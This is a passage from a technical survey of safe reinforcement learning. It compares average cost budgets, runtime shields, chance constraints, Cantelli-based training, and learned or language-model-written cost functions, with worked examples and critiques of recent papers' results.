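3. It chooses the policy with the most expected reward among those whose expected cost is at most d, minus a safety margin, under every candidate. The margin covers the gap between the closest candidate and the truth, so the budget also holds under the true dynamics.
4. It also requires the policy to visit situations in which the model is still uncertain. When no safe policy can meet this requirement, there is little left to learn, and exploration stops.

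The proof assumes that the starting model is within a known distance of the truth and that at least one policy is safe under all dynamics within that distance. In theory, the number of candidates needed can be very large, but Vignola and colleagues used 30 in their Gaussian process experiments and observed that far fewer than the theoretical number were enough.

They tested the method on two standard simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a moving cart, with five random seeds each. It stayed within the budget throughout training and came close to the best achievable reward. A version that enforced the budget only under the average model, instead of under every candidate model, exceeded the budget on both tasks. The main experiments used a faster sampling method that the proof does not cover, but a version that follows the theory more closely also produced no violations.

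After each training episode, they measured both the mean and the worst of five evaluation runs, and the worst run also stayed within the budget. This is evidence about individual runs, which the theorem does not provide, but five runs are too few to support a small ε.

For the race car, they replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks, noting that the theorems do not carry over to this version. They first gave it 25,000 recorded transitions from a safe but mediocre driving policy. Over 75 further episodes, repeated with three random seeds, the car improved on that policy and its average cost stayed within the budget of 15, while the version that relied on an average estimate had higher costs. In simulation, the neural version stayed within budget on five tasks, including some from Safety Gym, with 25 training runs on each. Vignola and colleagues suggest that future work could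 address safety at every state instead of expected total cost.

### Turning the budget into a limit for each step

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, starts from the objection that a policy can satisfy its budget on average and still take isolated unsafe actions. His reply is to keep the budget and enforce it while the system runs. Before every action, a shield works out how much of the budget is left and divides it by the number of steps left:

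limit at step t = (d − cost so far) / (H − t)

It then multiplies the limit by a factor of at most 1 that is smaller when traffic is dense or changing rapidly. If the policy proposes an action whose predicted cost exceeds the limit, the shield replaces it with a safer one.

With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the limit at the first step is 0.1 before any reduction for traffic. If the first 50 steps cost 2, 8 remains for the other 50 and the limit rises to 0.16. An action with a predicted cost of 0.3 would exceed the limit at either point.

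This changes the budget from an average into a cap on every run. No step can use more than what remains, so the total can't exceed d. As a quantitative specification, this is α = d and ε = 0. The result depends on the strong assumptions that the shield can predict an action's cost correctly and that some action always fits within the remaining budget. A car travelling at 10 m/s with 8 metres left to brake has no such action, and checking only the next step may not keep it out of that situation. Tomashevskiy's cost depends on the distance to other vehicles, which gives some warning, but he assumes that a fallback action exists rather than proving it.

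The rule also differs from his description, in which the limit tightens as cost accumulates. Suppose R of the budget remains for n steps. An approved action costs at most R/n, so the next limit is at least (R − R/n) / (n − 1), which equals R/n. Before the adjustment for traffic, the limit therefore falls only if an action costs more than the shield allowed.

Unused budget can accumulate until late in the run. With Safety Gym's cost of 1 per unsafe step and a budget of 25, the limit starts at 0.025, so the shield blocks every unsafe step. After 975 clean steps the limit reaches 1, and without the traffic factor the shield would let the robot spend the rest of the run in a hazard. The method therefore needs a cost that varies with the degree of danger, as Tomashevskiy's does.

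He tested the shield on four simulated driving tasks, each with four levels of change in the traffic. The driving policy was a DQN, a neural network that estimates the value of each available action, and he ran the same trained policy with and without the shield:

| Task | Collision rate without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | 0.112 | 0.012 |
| Highway | 0.086 | 0.005 |
| Intersection | 0.045 | 0.007 |
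| Racetrack | 0.086 | 0.003 |
| Average | 0.082 | 0.007 |

The average reduction is 91.6%, but oddities in the detailed results make these figures hard to rely on. The same standard deviations appear beside collision rates, risk scores and distances, which have different scales. For merging without the shield, two of the collision rates are 0.1231 and 0.1992, and the minimum distances under the same conditions are 12.31 and 19.92. Independent measurements would be very unlikely to share the same digits.

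Even if the collision rates are right, they don't show that the budget caused the improvement. Tomashevskiy doesn't report the budgets he used or the total costs of the runs, and he compares the shield only with no shield. A shield with a fixed limit might have prevented as many collisions.

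## The view that costly runs must be rare

The delivery robot with an average budget of 25 met it while taking a route with a cost of 40 on 62.5% of its runs. A designer who objects to this can limit the share of such runs directly:

maximize E[ Σ γ^t r_t ] subject to P( V_unsafe(τ) > α ) ≤ ε

A chance constraint requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability, and a Markov decision process with such a constraint is called a chance-constrained Markov decision process. With α = 25 and ε = 0.01, the robot may take the short route on at most 1% of its runs, so its average reward falls from 8.5 to 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.04.

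The main argument for a chance constraint is that operators experience runs one at a time. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) gives the examples of a robot that destroys its own components and of a margin call, when a broker demands more money because an investor's losses have passed a limit. A low average loss over many years does not help an investor who gets a margin call this year. An operator can also see after each run whether its cost exceeded α and count how often this happens.

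A chance constraint can also permit policies that an average budget needlessly forbids. If a power line tolerates overload up to α, a policy that always stays just below α never violates the chance constraint. But its average cost is close to α, so an average budget low enough to make violations rare would rule it out.

But the delivery robot's violations come from its policy choosing the short route, not from bad luck. That route gives more reward, and the constraint allows it in 1% of runs. A designer who thinks of ε as an allowance for accidents may get a policy that uses it to collect more reward.

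### Why training for it is hard

The linear programme for average budgets works because a policy's average cost depends only on how often it takes each action in each state. The probability of exceeding a threshold also depends on which actions occur together in the same run.

Suppose a run has two steps, and at each step the robot can take a shortcut at a cost of 1. Costs are not discounted, and the threshold α is 1. Policy A takes only the first shortcut and policy B only the second, so neither ever exceeds the threshold. A policy halfway between them takes each shortcut independently with probability 1/2. On a quarter of its runs it takes both, for a total cost of 2, which exceeds the threshold. With ε = 0.1, A and B are acceptable but the policy halfway between them is not, so the set of acceptable policies isn't convex. Training usually improves a policy through many small changes, and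 here the path from one acceptable policy to a better one can pass through unacceptable ones.

If the robot instead tosses one coin before the run and then follows A or B to the end, it still takes each shortcut on half of its runs. The average cost remains 1, but the violation probability falls to zero. The two ways of behaving are identical in a linear programme that contains only visit frequencies.

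Lu and Yi show that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, even if the transition model is known and involves no chance. This means that no known algorithm solves every large instance in a reasonable time. Their proof expresses the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable set of items a bag can hold, as a policy problem. The agent passes a row of items and may take or skip each one. Taking an item earns its value as reward and adds its weight as cost, and α is the weight the bag can hold. An algorithm that always found the best policy would therefore solve every knapsack problem.

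### Adding the remaining budget to the state

The best action can depend on the cost already incurred, which the ordinary state doesn't include. The standard remedy is to add it:

1. Start each run with a remaining budget b_0 = α.
2. After each step, subtract the discounted cost, so that b_{t+1} = b_t − γ^t c_t. Because costs are never negative, the run violates the constraint exactly when the budget is below zero at the end.
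3. Let q_t(s, b) be the probability that a run in state s with budget b at step t will end with a negative budget. At the end of the run, q_H(s, b) is 1 if b < 0 and 0 otherwise.
4. Work backwards from there with

q_t(s, b) = E[ q_{t+1}(s′, b − γ^t c_t) ]

where the average is over the next state s′ and, if chance also affects it, the cost. The violation probability of the policy is q_0(s_0, α), averaged over the starting states. Like the recursion for expected cost, this is a Bellman equation, which computes a value at one state from the values at possible next states. The extra variable makes such an equation possible for violation probabilities.

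Suppose a robot makes a delivery with two legs. On each leg, it chooses between a shortcut, which gives a reward of 3 and has a 0.2 chance of a step in a hazard, and a detour, which gives a reward of 2 and has a 0.05 chance. Each step in a hazard has a cost of 10. The discount factor for costs is 0.9, rewards are not discounted, and α = 15.

Before the second leg, the remaining budget is 15 if the first leg was clean and 5 if it wasn't. A hazard on the second leg uses up 10 × 0.9 = 9. A budget of 15 covers this, so q_1(15) = 0 whatever the robot does. A budget of 5 does not, so q_1(5) is 0.2 if the robot takes the shortcut and 0.05 if it takes the detour. If the robot takes the shortcut on the first leg, then

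q_0(15) = 0.2 × q_1(5) + 0.8 × q_1(15) = 0.2 × q_1(5)

which is 0.04 or 0.01, depending on what the robot does with a budget of 5. The same calculation for other policies gives:

| Policy | Violation probability | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two detours | 0.0025 | 4 |
| One shortcut, one detour | 0.01 | 5 |
| Shortcut, then another only if the first leg was clean | 0.01 | 5.8 |
| Two shortcuts | 0.04 | 6 |

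With ε = 0.01, a robot that ignores its remaining budget can earn at most 5, while one that takes it into account earns 5.8 at the same violation probability.

The recursion also implies that a policy that maximizes reward under a chance constraint will ignore further costs once the budget is below zero, which an operator may not like. The violation probability is then 1 whatever happens next, so further costs make no difference to the constraint. If the delivery had a third leg, a robot that had met a hazard on both of the first two would have no reason to avoid the shortcut.

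### Bellman distributional certificates

The hand calculation assumed a known transition model and a budget with only a few possible values. Lu and Yi learn from samples instead of assuming a known model, and use rounding to handle budgets that can take any value. Their method produces a "Bellman distributional certificate", an upper bound on the violation probability of every policy under consideration.

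The rounding is conservative, so any run that stays within the rounded budget also stays within the true one. In their experiment with a battery on an electricity network, the budget α is 0.30, the discount factor γ is 0.85 and no step costs more than 1. They cut the endless run off after 48 steps, when all later costs together can add at most 0.005, and subtract this amount from the budget at the start. They measure the remaining 0.295 in units of 0.0015, which gives 196.7 units, and round down to 196. They round each discounted cost up, so a cost of 0.1 at step 3, worth 0.0614 after discounting, uses 41 units instead of 40.9.

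A run with an unsafe value of 0.23 could in principle fail the rounded test even though the threshold is 0.30, because the rounding and the allowance for later costs can take up as much as 0.077 over 48 steps. A finer grid reduces this loss but needs a larger table. The battery problem has 176 states, so with 198 budget values and 48 steps its table already has about 1.7 million entries. A second constraint with the same grid would multiply that by 198.

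To deal with the unknown transition model, the method takes n sampled next states from the simulator for every pair of a state and an action. It then considers every distribution p that is close enough to the observed frequencies P̂:

KL( P̂ ‖ p ) ≤ [ (k − 1) log(n + 1) + log( |S||A| / β ) ] / n

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and k is the largest number of next states that can follow any one action. At each step of the backward recursion, the method uses the distribution in this set that makes a violation most likely. The set includes distributions that give a positive probability to a next state that never appeared in the sample. In the battery problem, with β = 0.05, such a state can have a probability of 3% after 1,000 samples and 0.7% after 5,000.

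With confidence 1 − β, every true distribution lies in its set, in which case the table gives an upper bound on the violation probability of every policy. This is the main advance over testing policies separately, because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states, and runs of one policy don't certify another. Here the same samples give bounds for all policies, including the one the algorithm selects using those samples.

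Lu and Yi prove that, up to logarithmic factors and a factor of k, the total number of samples needed is of the order of

|S||A| × [ 1 / ((1 − γ)³ ν²) + 1 / ((1 − γ) ρ²) ]

The algorithm then returns, with confidence 1 − β, a policy that satisfies the chance constraint and earns at most ν less than the best policy with a safety margin, meaning one whose violation probability, measured on the rounded budget, is at most ε − ρ. The first term comes from estimating rewards and is the same as in reinforcement learning without constraints. The second comes from certifying safety close to the limit.

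They also prove a lower bound with the same two terms, so no other method can do much better in the worst case. For the safety term, they construct problems in which each state has one safe action and others that are only slightly more dangerous. The learner has to distinguish failure probabilities of about (1 − γ)/4 per step that differ by an amount proportional to ρ(1 − γ). Distinguishing them takes about 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) samples per action, and the learner has to do it for nearly every state.

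These results support the conclusion that a chance constraint can be computationally hard without requiring much more data than a budget on average cost. They are less encouraging when violations must be very rare. The margin ρ can't be larger than ε, so with ε = 0.001 the factor 1/ρ² in the guarantee is at least a million.

The upper bound also depends on two assumptions. The first is that only a few next states can follow any action, and that the user knows the maximum number. A delivery robot whose position shifts by a normally distributed amount doesn't satisfy this. The second is a planning oracle, a solver that finds the best certified policy once the table is available. The paper itself proves that this computation is NP-hard, so the theorem bounds the number of samples but not the computing time.

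### Tests on a small problem and an electricity network

In both experiments, Lu and Yi keep the number of policies small enough to check them all. The first uses a synthetic chain of eight states, with a safe and a risky action in each, which gives 256 policies. The safe action earns 0.45 and has a 0.2% chance of leading to a bad state, while the risky action earns 0.72 to 0.87 and has a 1.4% to 4% chance. The bad state costs 1, and the experiment uses γ = 0.95, α = 0.5 and ε = 0.13.

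With 1,000 samples or fewer for each state and action, the method produced no policy because it could not certify any. With 2,000, it produced a policy in 30 of 150 trials, and with 5,000 or more, it did so in every trial. Every policy it produced satisfied the constraint. With 8 million samples, the average return was 4.400, just below the best possible 4.404.

The comparison method limits the average unsafe value to ε × α, which guarantees the chance constraint by Markov's inequality. Its average return was 3.908, so the direct approach's average return was about 13% higher here for the same guarantee.

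The second experiment simulates a battery at one point of the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard power-engineering test network. The state is the battery's charge, the time of day and demand. The five actions charge or discharge the battery at different rates or leave it idle. The cost is the severity of the worst overload on any line, and the probability that the discounted total cost exceeds 0.30 must be at most 0.15. The method chooses among 145 simple policies, such as discharging when demand and charge are both above set levels.

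Across 60 trials, the method produced no policy with 1,000 samples per state and action. With 1,500, it produced one in 59 trials, but with up to 3,500 samples it only chose an overly cautious policy with a return of 4.452. With 5,000 samples per state and action (4.4 million in total) or more, it found the best policy in every trial, with a return of 4.464. The comparison method, which could also choose at random between policies before each run, produced no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer. Its return could not have exceeded 4.455 even with a perfect model.

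The gain over the comparison method is therefore about 0.2% on the electricity network. Both methods try to satisfy the same chance constraint, so neither experiment tests whether a chance constraint makes a system safer than an ordinary budget on average cost. The violation limits of 13% and 15% are also well above what most people would call rare.

Lu and Yi's second algorithm, for stochastic policies, adjusts the policy directly from sampled runs, counting how many exceed the threshold, and then checks the result on fresh runs. On the eight-state chain it used 168 million training runs. The accepted policy had a violation probability of 0.126 and a return of 4.295. That return was lower than the best deterministic policy's, and a numerical search found that a stochastic policy could reach 4.510. The theory guarantees only that training approaches a point where small changes to the policy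 no longer help.

### Bounding the probability with a mean and a variance

Counting violations gives a weak training signal because violations are supposed to be rare. If 2% of runs exceed the threshold, a batch of 100 runs contains two violations on average, and about 13% of batches contain none. The algorithm can't learn which actions to avoid from a batch without violations. Tangri and Calliess show that the variance of an estimate based on such counts, divided by the square of the estimate's size, grows in proportion to 1/p as the violation probability p shrinks.

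Their method, Canary, replaces the count with Cantelli's inequality. If the unsafe value has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then for any λ > 0

P( V_unsafe ≥ μ + λ ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + λ²)

Setting λ = α − μ gives a bound on the probability of exceeding the threshold. To make sure that this probability is at most ε, it is enough to require

σ² / (σ² + (α − μ)²) ≤ ε

Rearranging the terms gives

μ + σ √(1/ε − 1) ≤ α

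For ε = 0.02 the square root is exactly 7, so the average run has to stay seven standard deviations below the threshold.

With a limit of 2%, Canary's constraint requires the mean to be at least seven standard deviations below the threshold α, which is a large margin. Suppose the unsafe values of a policy follow a normal distribution with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 14, and α = 100. About 1.6% of runs exceed the threshold, so the policy meets the limit. But Cantelli's inequality gives a bound of 196 / (196 + 900), or about 18%, so the policy fails Canary's constraint.

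No tighter bound is possible from the mean and variance alone. For example, a policy might have a cost of 0 on 98% of runs and 100 on the other 2%. Its mean cost is 2 and its standard deviation is 14, so a cost of 100 is seven standard deviations above the mean. The bound on the probability of a cost at least that high is 2%, which is the actual share of such runs.

The mean of V_unsafe is already a sum over steps, and the mean of its square can be written as one too. If y_t is the discounted cost incurred before step t, then

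V_unsafe² = Σ γ^t ( γ^t c_t² + 2 y_t c_t )

With γ = 1 and costs of 3 and 4, the two terms are 9 and 16 + 2 × 3 × 4 = 40, which sum to 49, or 7². The algorithm must therefore add the cost so far to the state, as in the remaining-budget method, but it can then estimate the variance like any other cumulative cost. Canary uses these estimates in an extended version of CPO. If the mean is above the threshold, it first lowers the mean. If only the Cantelli condition fails, it tries to satisfy that condition. Otherwise, it raises the reward.

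Every run with a nonzero cost contributes to the mean and variance, even if its cost is far below the threshold. This makes the estimates stable for small ε, as long as costs are common. If nearly all runs have no cost and a few are catastrophic, the estimates lose this stability.

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary with ε = 0.02 on three simulated tasks, training 30 times on each. In EcoAnt a four-legged robot has to run fast on a limited battery, in PointGoal a robot has to reach a target among hazards, and in IcyLake an agent crosses a small grid with icy tiles. The table gives the share of runs over the threshold in the second half of training, with the average reward in brackets. CPO counts violations, while CVaR-CPO and CPPO limit the average cost of the worst runs:

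| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2% (81) | 1.1% (4.0) | 1.6% (0.67) |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8% (123) | 1.5% (6.4) | 2.0% (0.93) |
| CPPO | 4.8% (48) | 4.5% (7.3) | 35.4% (1.0) |
| CPO | 3.0% (203) | 6.0% (12.1) | 4.1% (0.96) |
| PPO, no constraint | 69.4% (1,321) | 51.2% (69.0) | 30.8% (1.0) |

Canary had the lowest violation rate on every task. Its rate was within the limit in all 30 training runs on EcoAnt and in 87% of runs on each of the other two tasks. CVaR-CPO also met the limit in 87% of runs on PointGoal and earned more reward there, so Canary's lead is less clear than it looks from the averages. Canary's caution also reduced its reward. On EcoAnt, its violation rate was a tenth of the limit, and it earned well under half as much reward as CPO. On PointGoal, it earned about a third as much as CPO, though CPO exceeded the limit on both tasks.

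On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every training run ended with a policy that did not satisfy the Cantelli condition, which requires the average cost to be at least seven standard deviations below the threshold. The average was typically 6.1 standard deviations below it on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. At those distances, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the probability of exceeding the threshold is at most about 2.6% and 3.8%, so the evidence that these policies meet the 2% limit comes from measurement.

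These experiments are a strong argument against replacing the factor of seven with the value for a normal distribution, which is about 2. Under a normal distribution, the violation rates at 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations would be around one in a billion and one in ten million. The measured rates were about 2 million and 30,000 times higher. The trained robots rarely had costly runs, but the costs of those runs were far above average.

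### Requiring the task as well as safety

If standing still incurs no cost, a policy can satisfy any limit on costly runs by doing very little. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, prevent this by including the task in the probability constraint. In their example, a warehouse vehicle must have at least a stated probability of reaching a loading dock without hitting a worker, while using as little battery charge as possible on average.

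This constraint doesn't need a remaining budget, because success depends only on which states the vehicle visits. Pan and colleagues define a value that is −M at the dock and M in any unsafe state, where M is a fixed positive number, and work backwards from there with a discounted Bellman equation. If the value V at the start is negative, the probability of success is at least −V/M.

Discounting can make this bound very weak. A successful run of T steps contributes only γ^T, so with γ = 0.99 and a journey of 200 steps the bound is at most about 13%, even if the vehicle always succeeds. They correct for this using an estimate of the average γ^T over successful runs, but the corrected number is an approximation and no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

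### Humanoid and aerial robots

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) applied a chance-constraint method to real machines in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their constraint requires a robot to stay within a set of safe states for a whole run with a probability of at least 1 − ε, so a run that enters even one unsafe state counts as a violation.

The method, RSGF-RL, limits the share of the remaining safety margin that each training update may use. For example, if the violation probability must not exceed 5% and the current policy's is 4%, an update that may use a tenth of the margin can raise it to at most 4.1%. Within the limit on each update, the algorithm changes the policy in a direction as close as possible to the one that improves reward. The rule works like a barrier certificate, but it constrains the policy during training instead of the robot's position.

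If the estimates were exact, training that starts from a safe policy would never produce an unsafe one. In practice, the estimates come from a finite number of runs, which causes sampling error, and common algorithms such as PPO add systematic error. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy exceeds its limit by no more than an amount that depends on both errors. More runs reduce only the sampling error.

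Learning tended to stall when they trained the robots on the chance constraint itself, which they think may be because violations are such a sparse signal. They instead used a cumulative cost for time spent in unsafe states, with a small credit for staying well inside the safe set. Apart from a correction for discounting, limiting this cost keeps the average number of unsafe steps per run at or below ε, so the probability of any unsafe step in a run is also at most ε.

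This is an ordinary average budget, set very low, and it can be much stricter than the chance constraint. A run of the humanoid robot lasts 10 seconds, or 500 decisions. If 1% of runs had 100 unsafe steps each and the rest had none, the policy would meet a chance constraint with ε = 0.01, but its average of one unsafe step per run would be a hundred times the budget.

For the humanoid, a Unitree G1, they trained policies in simulation to walk, squat and crawl. The safe set for walking requires the robot to keep its base at least 0.67 metres above the ground, lean no further than a set limit, and keep its centre of pressure between its feet. For squatting, the base must stay above 0.4 metres, and for crawling, the base and head must stay below 0.2 metres. They also trained a small Crazyflie drone to fly to changing targets while avoiding obstacles, some of which moved towards it.

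In simulation, with five training runs per method, RSGF-RL produced far fewer runs with a violation than ordinary PPO on walking and earned a similar reward. On squatting, it was safer than both CPO and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, and it performed the task better than CPO. The paper plots violation rates during training but doesn't state final values in the text, so it is hard to say how rare violations became. The policies then ran on the real robots without further training, and the drone avoided two obstacles coming towards it. Such a demonstration shows that the policy works outside the simulator, but not whether the probability of a violation is 1% or 10%.

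Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments used fewer runs per update and larger updates than the theorems require, and that they have no tight bounds on the systematic errors. They also found that PPO with a simple penalty for unsafe states did about as well on squatting as RSGF-RL when the penalty was the right size. The right size varied greatly between tasks, and they knew of no way to choose it in advance.

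## Whether unsafe behaviour can be written down in a large state space

For the walking humanoid, Mestres and colleagues described safety with three conditions on its posture. These are enough to classify each of the robot's enormous number of possible states as safe or unsafe. Singh and Easwaran, by contrast, argue that in many complex domains it may not be feasible to define the set of unsafe states, and they rely instead on costs that a simulator reports at each step.

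### The argument from counting

Their reason is that defining the set would mean evaluating a safety or cost function at every state. A system with ten state variables, each rounded to one of 100 values, has 100^10 = 10^20 states. A computer that checks a billion states per second would need about 3,200 years to check them all, and each additional variable multiplies the number of states by 100.

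A tester who uses costs has much less to do, because the simulator evaluates the cost function only on states that the test runs visit. Testing 10,000 runs of 100 steps each takes a million evaluations, however large the state space is. Ignoring the other states loses nothing important, since a state that the policy never reaches can't contribute to its violation probability. As with any test by sampled runs, a retrained policy needs new runs.

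### A short rule also defines a set

There are too many unsafe states to list, but engineers rarely need a list. Suppose one of the ten variables is the distance to the nearest wall, and a state is unsafe when this variable has one of its five lowest values. This condition marks 5 × 10^18 states as unsafe, and a program can check it instantly for any state.

Anyone who can write a cost function has also written down an unsafe set, namely the states with a positive cost:

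{ s : c(s) > 0 }

Conversely, any unsafe set defines an indicator cost, which is 1 inside the set and 0 outside. Both descriptions require the same knowledge of what is dangerous, and if a cost function is short enough to write down, so is the set.

Singh and Easwaran's own experiments fit this objection. The hazard is an ellipse in the navigation task, every position left of −0.95 in a task where a car has to climb a hill, and every position more than 1 from the centre in a task where a cart balances a pole. Each step in the hazard has a cost of 10 in the first two tasks and 5 in the third. According to a footnote to the navigation task, the simulator uses the hazard region to generate costs, but the verification algorithm has no access to the region. Singh and Easwaran also used the hazard regions to check their results, by counting the sampled states that lay in both the hazard and the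 region covered by the guarantee. For navigation, they counted 54,641 with the undertrained policy and 2,431 with the better one.

The experiments therefore show that a verifier can work without the unsafe set in tasks where somebody had already written that set down in one line. This situation is still realistic, because a tester may receive another company's simulator as a closed program and be able to read the costs without seeing the rule that produces them.

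A safety rule that can be run but not inspected isn't enough for a proof. To check a barrier certificate, an engineer has to show that the certified region contains no unsafe states, which means reasoning about the rule over the whole region. A tester who samples runs needs the rule's value only at the visited states. This advantage comes from sampling, and it would be just as large if the simulator reported only "safe" or "unsafe" at each step.

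Unlike a set, a cost assigns a number to unsafe behaviour. In Vignola and colleagues' race car experiment, the kinetic energy lost in a collision distinguishes a scrape from a crash, whereas a set of all contacts treats them alike. Costs also accumulate, so a user can accept two steps in a hazard and reject three, as in the delivery robot example with a threshold of α = 20. I think these are better reasons for using costs than the size of the state space.

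### Hazards that nobody foresaw

A cost function normally assigns zero cost to anything its designer did not think of. If a delivery robot's simulator assigns costs only to hazard zones and collisions, a robot that parks in front of a fire exit has an unsafe value of 0, and a tester can certify it as safe at any chosen confidence level.

A list or rule for unsafe states has the same gap. A rule for safe states, like the one for the humanoid, has the opposite default, so a posture that nobody considered counts as a violation if it falls outside the permitted range. A designer can give a cost function this default too, by assigning a cost to every state outside a range known to be harmless, but this also penalises unfamiliar states that would have done no harm. The default helps only with variables that appear in the rule. The humanoid's conditions cover its own posture, so they don't account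 for a person standing in its way.

### Variables that the state leaves out

A car travelling at 10 m/s needs 10 metres to stop on a dry road, where it can brake at 5 m/s², but 25 metres on ice, where it can brake at only 2 m/s². If it is 12 metres from a wall, it can stop in time on the dry road but will crash on the ice. If the state contains only speed and distance, a cost meant to warn of a coming collision has to be the same in both cases.

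A simulator knows the friction and can use it to calculate costs, but an agent on a real road can only infer it from how the car responds. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, give simulated robots this ability. Gravity, friction, mass, damping and inertia change from one episode to the next, and the agent observes none of them. It predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions learned beforehand:

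predicted next state = Σ b_i g_i(s, a)

The functions g_i stay fixed. The agent recalculates the weights b_i from recent transitions by least squares and adds them to the policy's input as a summary of current conditions. A shield uses the same predictions to reject actions that would bring the robot too close to an obstacle, with a margin that depends on how wrong recent predictions have been.

Kwon and colleagues trained the agents with parameter values between 0.3 and 1.7, then tested them outside that range, with values down to 0.15 and up to 2.5. They report a better balance of reward and cost than six existing methods, even though those methods received the true parameter values. The extra computation was modest. For a car driving to a goal, an episode took 5.05 seconds instead of 3.94.

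This deals with hidden variables that affect what happens next, but the costs still depend on quantities the robot can observe or predict, such as its distance from an obstacle. If the harm depends on something nobody measures, such as the temperature inside a motor, better predictions of the robot's movement will not reveal the cost.

### Properties of a sequence

Another gap is that the sum of costs covers a whole run, but each cost depends on a single step, which can be too little to identify unsafe behaviour. Prashant and Easwaran give the example of a vehicle whose average speed exceeds a limit.

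Suppose the limit is an average of 55 km/h over any two consecutive steps, and compare two runs:

- Run A has speeds of 60, 40, 60 and 40. Every pair averages 50, so the run is acceptable.
- Run B has speeds of 40, 60, 60 and 40. The middle pair averages 60, so the run violates the limit.

Runs A and B contain the same four speeds in a different order. Without discounting, any cost that depends only on the current speed has the same total for both, so no threshold on that total can accept A and reject B.

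Prashant and Easwaran respond by labelling trajectories and parts of trajectories instead of states. A function U gives each one the value 1 if it is safe and −1 if it is not. This can express any property of a sequence, but it doesn't measure how safe or unsafe a trajectory is.

Another way is to add memory to the state, as with the remaining budget for chance constraints. Let m_t be whatever the cost function needs to know about the past. The simulator updates it at every step and charges a cost that depends on it:

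m_{t+1} = u(m_t, s_t, a_t)

c_t = c(s_t, a_t, m_t)

In the example, m_t is the previous speed, and the cost is 1 when the average of the current and previous speeds is above 55. Run A then has a total cost of 0 and run B has a total cost of 1. The pair (s_t, m_t) has the Markov property whenever s_t does, so all the usual methods apply to the larger state. For testing, only the simulator has to store m_t, but an agent that is supposed to avoid violations also has to observe it.

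A rule that limits average speed over one minute, with ten readings per second, requires the state to include 599 past speeds. If each can take 100 values, this multiplies the number of states by 10^1198. There were already too many unsafe states to list before the past speeds were added, but the rule can still be written in one line that compares an average with a limit. The designer can often use less memory. For example, enforcing an average speed between two cameras only requires storing the time when the car passed the first one.

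Adding memory fixes the cost function only if someone knows which property to check and sensors record the quantities needed to check it.

### Cost functions written by a language model

Writing costs by hand requires an engineer who knows what every state variable means. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to write them instead. Its policies learn offline, using only recorded runs. Recordings of dangerous machines contain few accidents, because someone usually stops the machine in time. The last states before such an intervention look safe even though a violation would soon have followed, as with the car 8 metres from a wall at 10 m/s.

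Their method, PROCO, has four stages:

1. The language model receives an explanation of the state variables, a description of the safety constraint in ordinary language, and an instruction to be stricter than the description. It then writes a cost function.
2. A program applies the function to a small set of recorded unsafe steps, at most 100. The function has to flag all of them.
3. The program measures what share of the safe recordings the function flags, which has to lie within a range chosen beforehand. If the function fails either check, the language model gets the results and tries again.
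4. A model of the dynamics, learned from the recordings, simulates short continuations of recorded runs. The continuations that the function flags become training examples of danger.

The function is strict to limit the effect of errors in the dynamics model. If it also flags states close to the unsafe ones, a doomed state is fewer simulated steps away from a flagged one, and those errors have less time to build up.

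Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing offline algorithms and tested them on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They removed all unsafe steps from the training data and kept 100 per task for the check. They count a task as safe if the mean cost of a run is at most 10. In the table, the first number in each pair is without PROCO and the second with it:

| Algorithm | Mean cost per run | Safe tasks out of 17 | Normalized reward |
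|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 107 → 6.0 | 0 → 15 | 0.50 → 0.14 |
| CAPS | 50 → 6.9 | 1 → 12 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
| LSPC | 70 → 14 | 2 → 8 | 0.38 → 0.19 |

Cost fell sharply, but FISOR and CAPS lost more than two thirds of their reward. The comparison also favours PROCO, since the original algorithms had no unsafe examples to learn from. When Xue and colleagues put all the unsafe recordings back, adding PROCO to FISOR became a trade-off between safety and reward.

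These results describe the trained policies, and the cost function is only one of several parts that shaped them. Safety was poor when Xue and colleagues left out either the instruction to be strict or the checks. Results were similar with o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the policies were less safe with DeepSeek R1. So a language model's first draft was not reliable even on tasks that involve avoiding circles on the floor and keeping to speed limits. The written function also depends on how the constraint is described, and a language model may leave out the fire exit if nobody mentions it.

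### Costs inferred from stopped runs

People can often recognize danger that they could not have described in advance. A safety driver who takes the wheel has judged that something was wrong without writing any rule. But the takeover records only when the driver intervened, and the mistake may have come much earlier.

*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) spreads this single signal over the steps of the run. Each recorded run is labelled 1 if a supervisor stopped it at a violation and 0 if not. A neural network reads the run from the beginning and predicts the label after every step. The inferred cost of a step is the change in the prediction at that step. A correction at the last step makes the costs sum to the true label.

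Here is the calculation for two invented runs of four steps:

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped run, prediction | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Stopped run, inferred cost | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Clean run, prediction | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Clean run, inferred cost | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

In the stopped run, most of the cost falls on steps 2 and 3, so the algorithm learns that the problem began before the stop. The costs sum to 1 for the stopped run and 0 for the clean one, however inaccurate the predictions are. Gelo and colleagues use this to prove that exactly the same policies keep the average cost within a budget before and after the redistribution.

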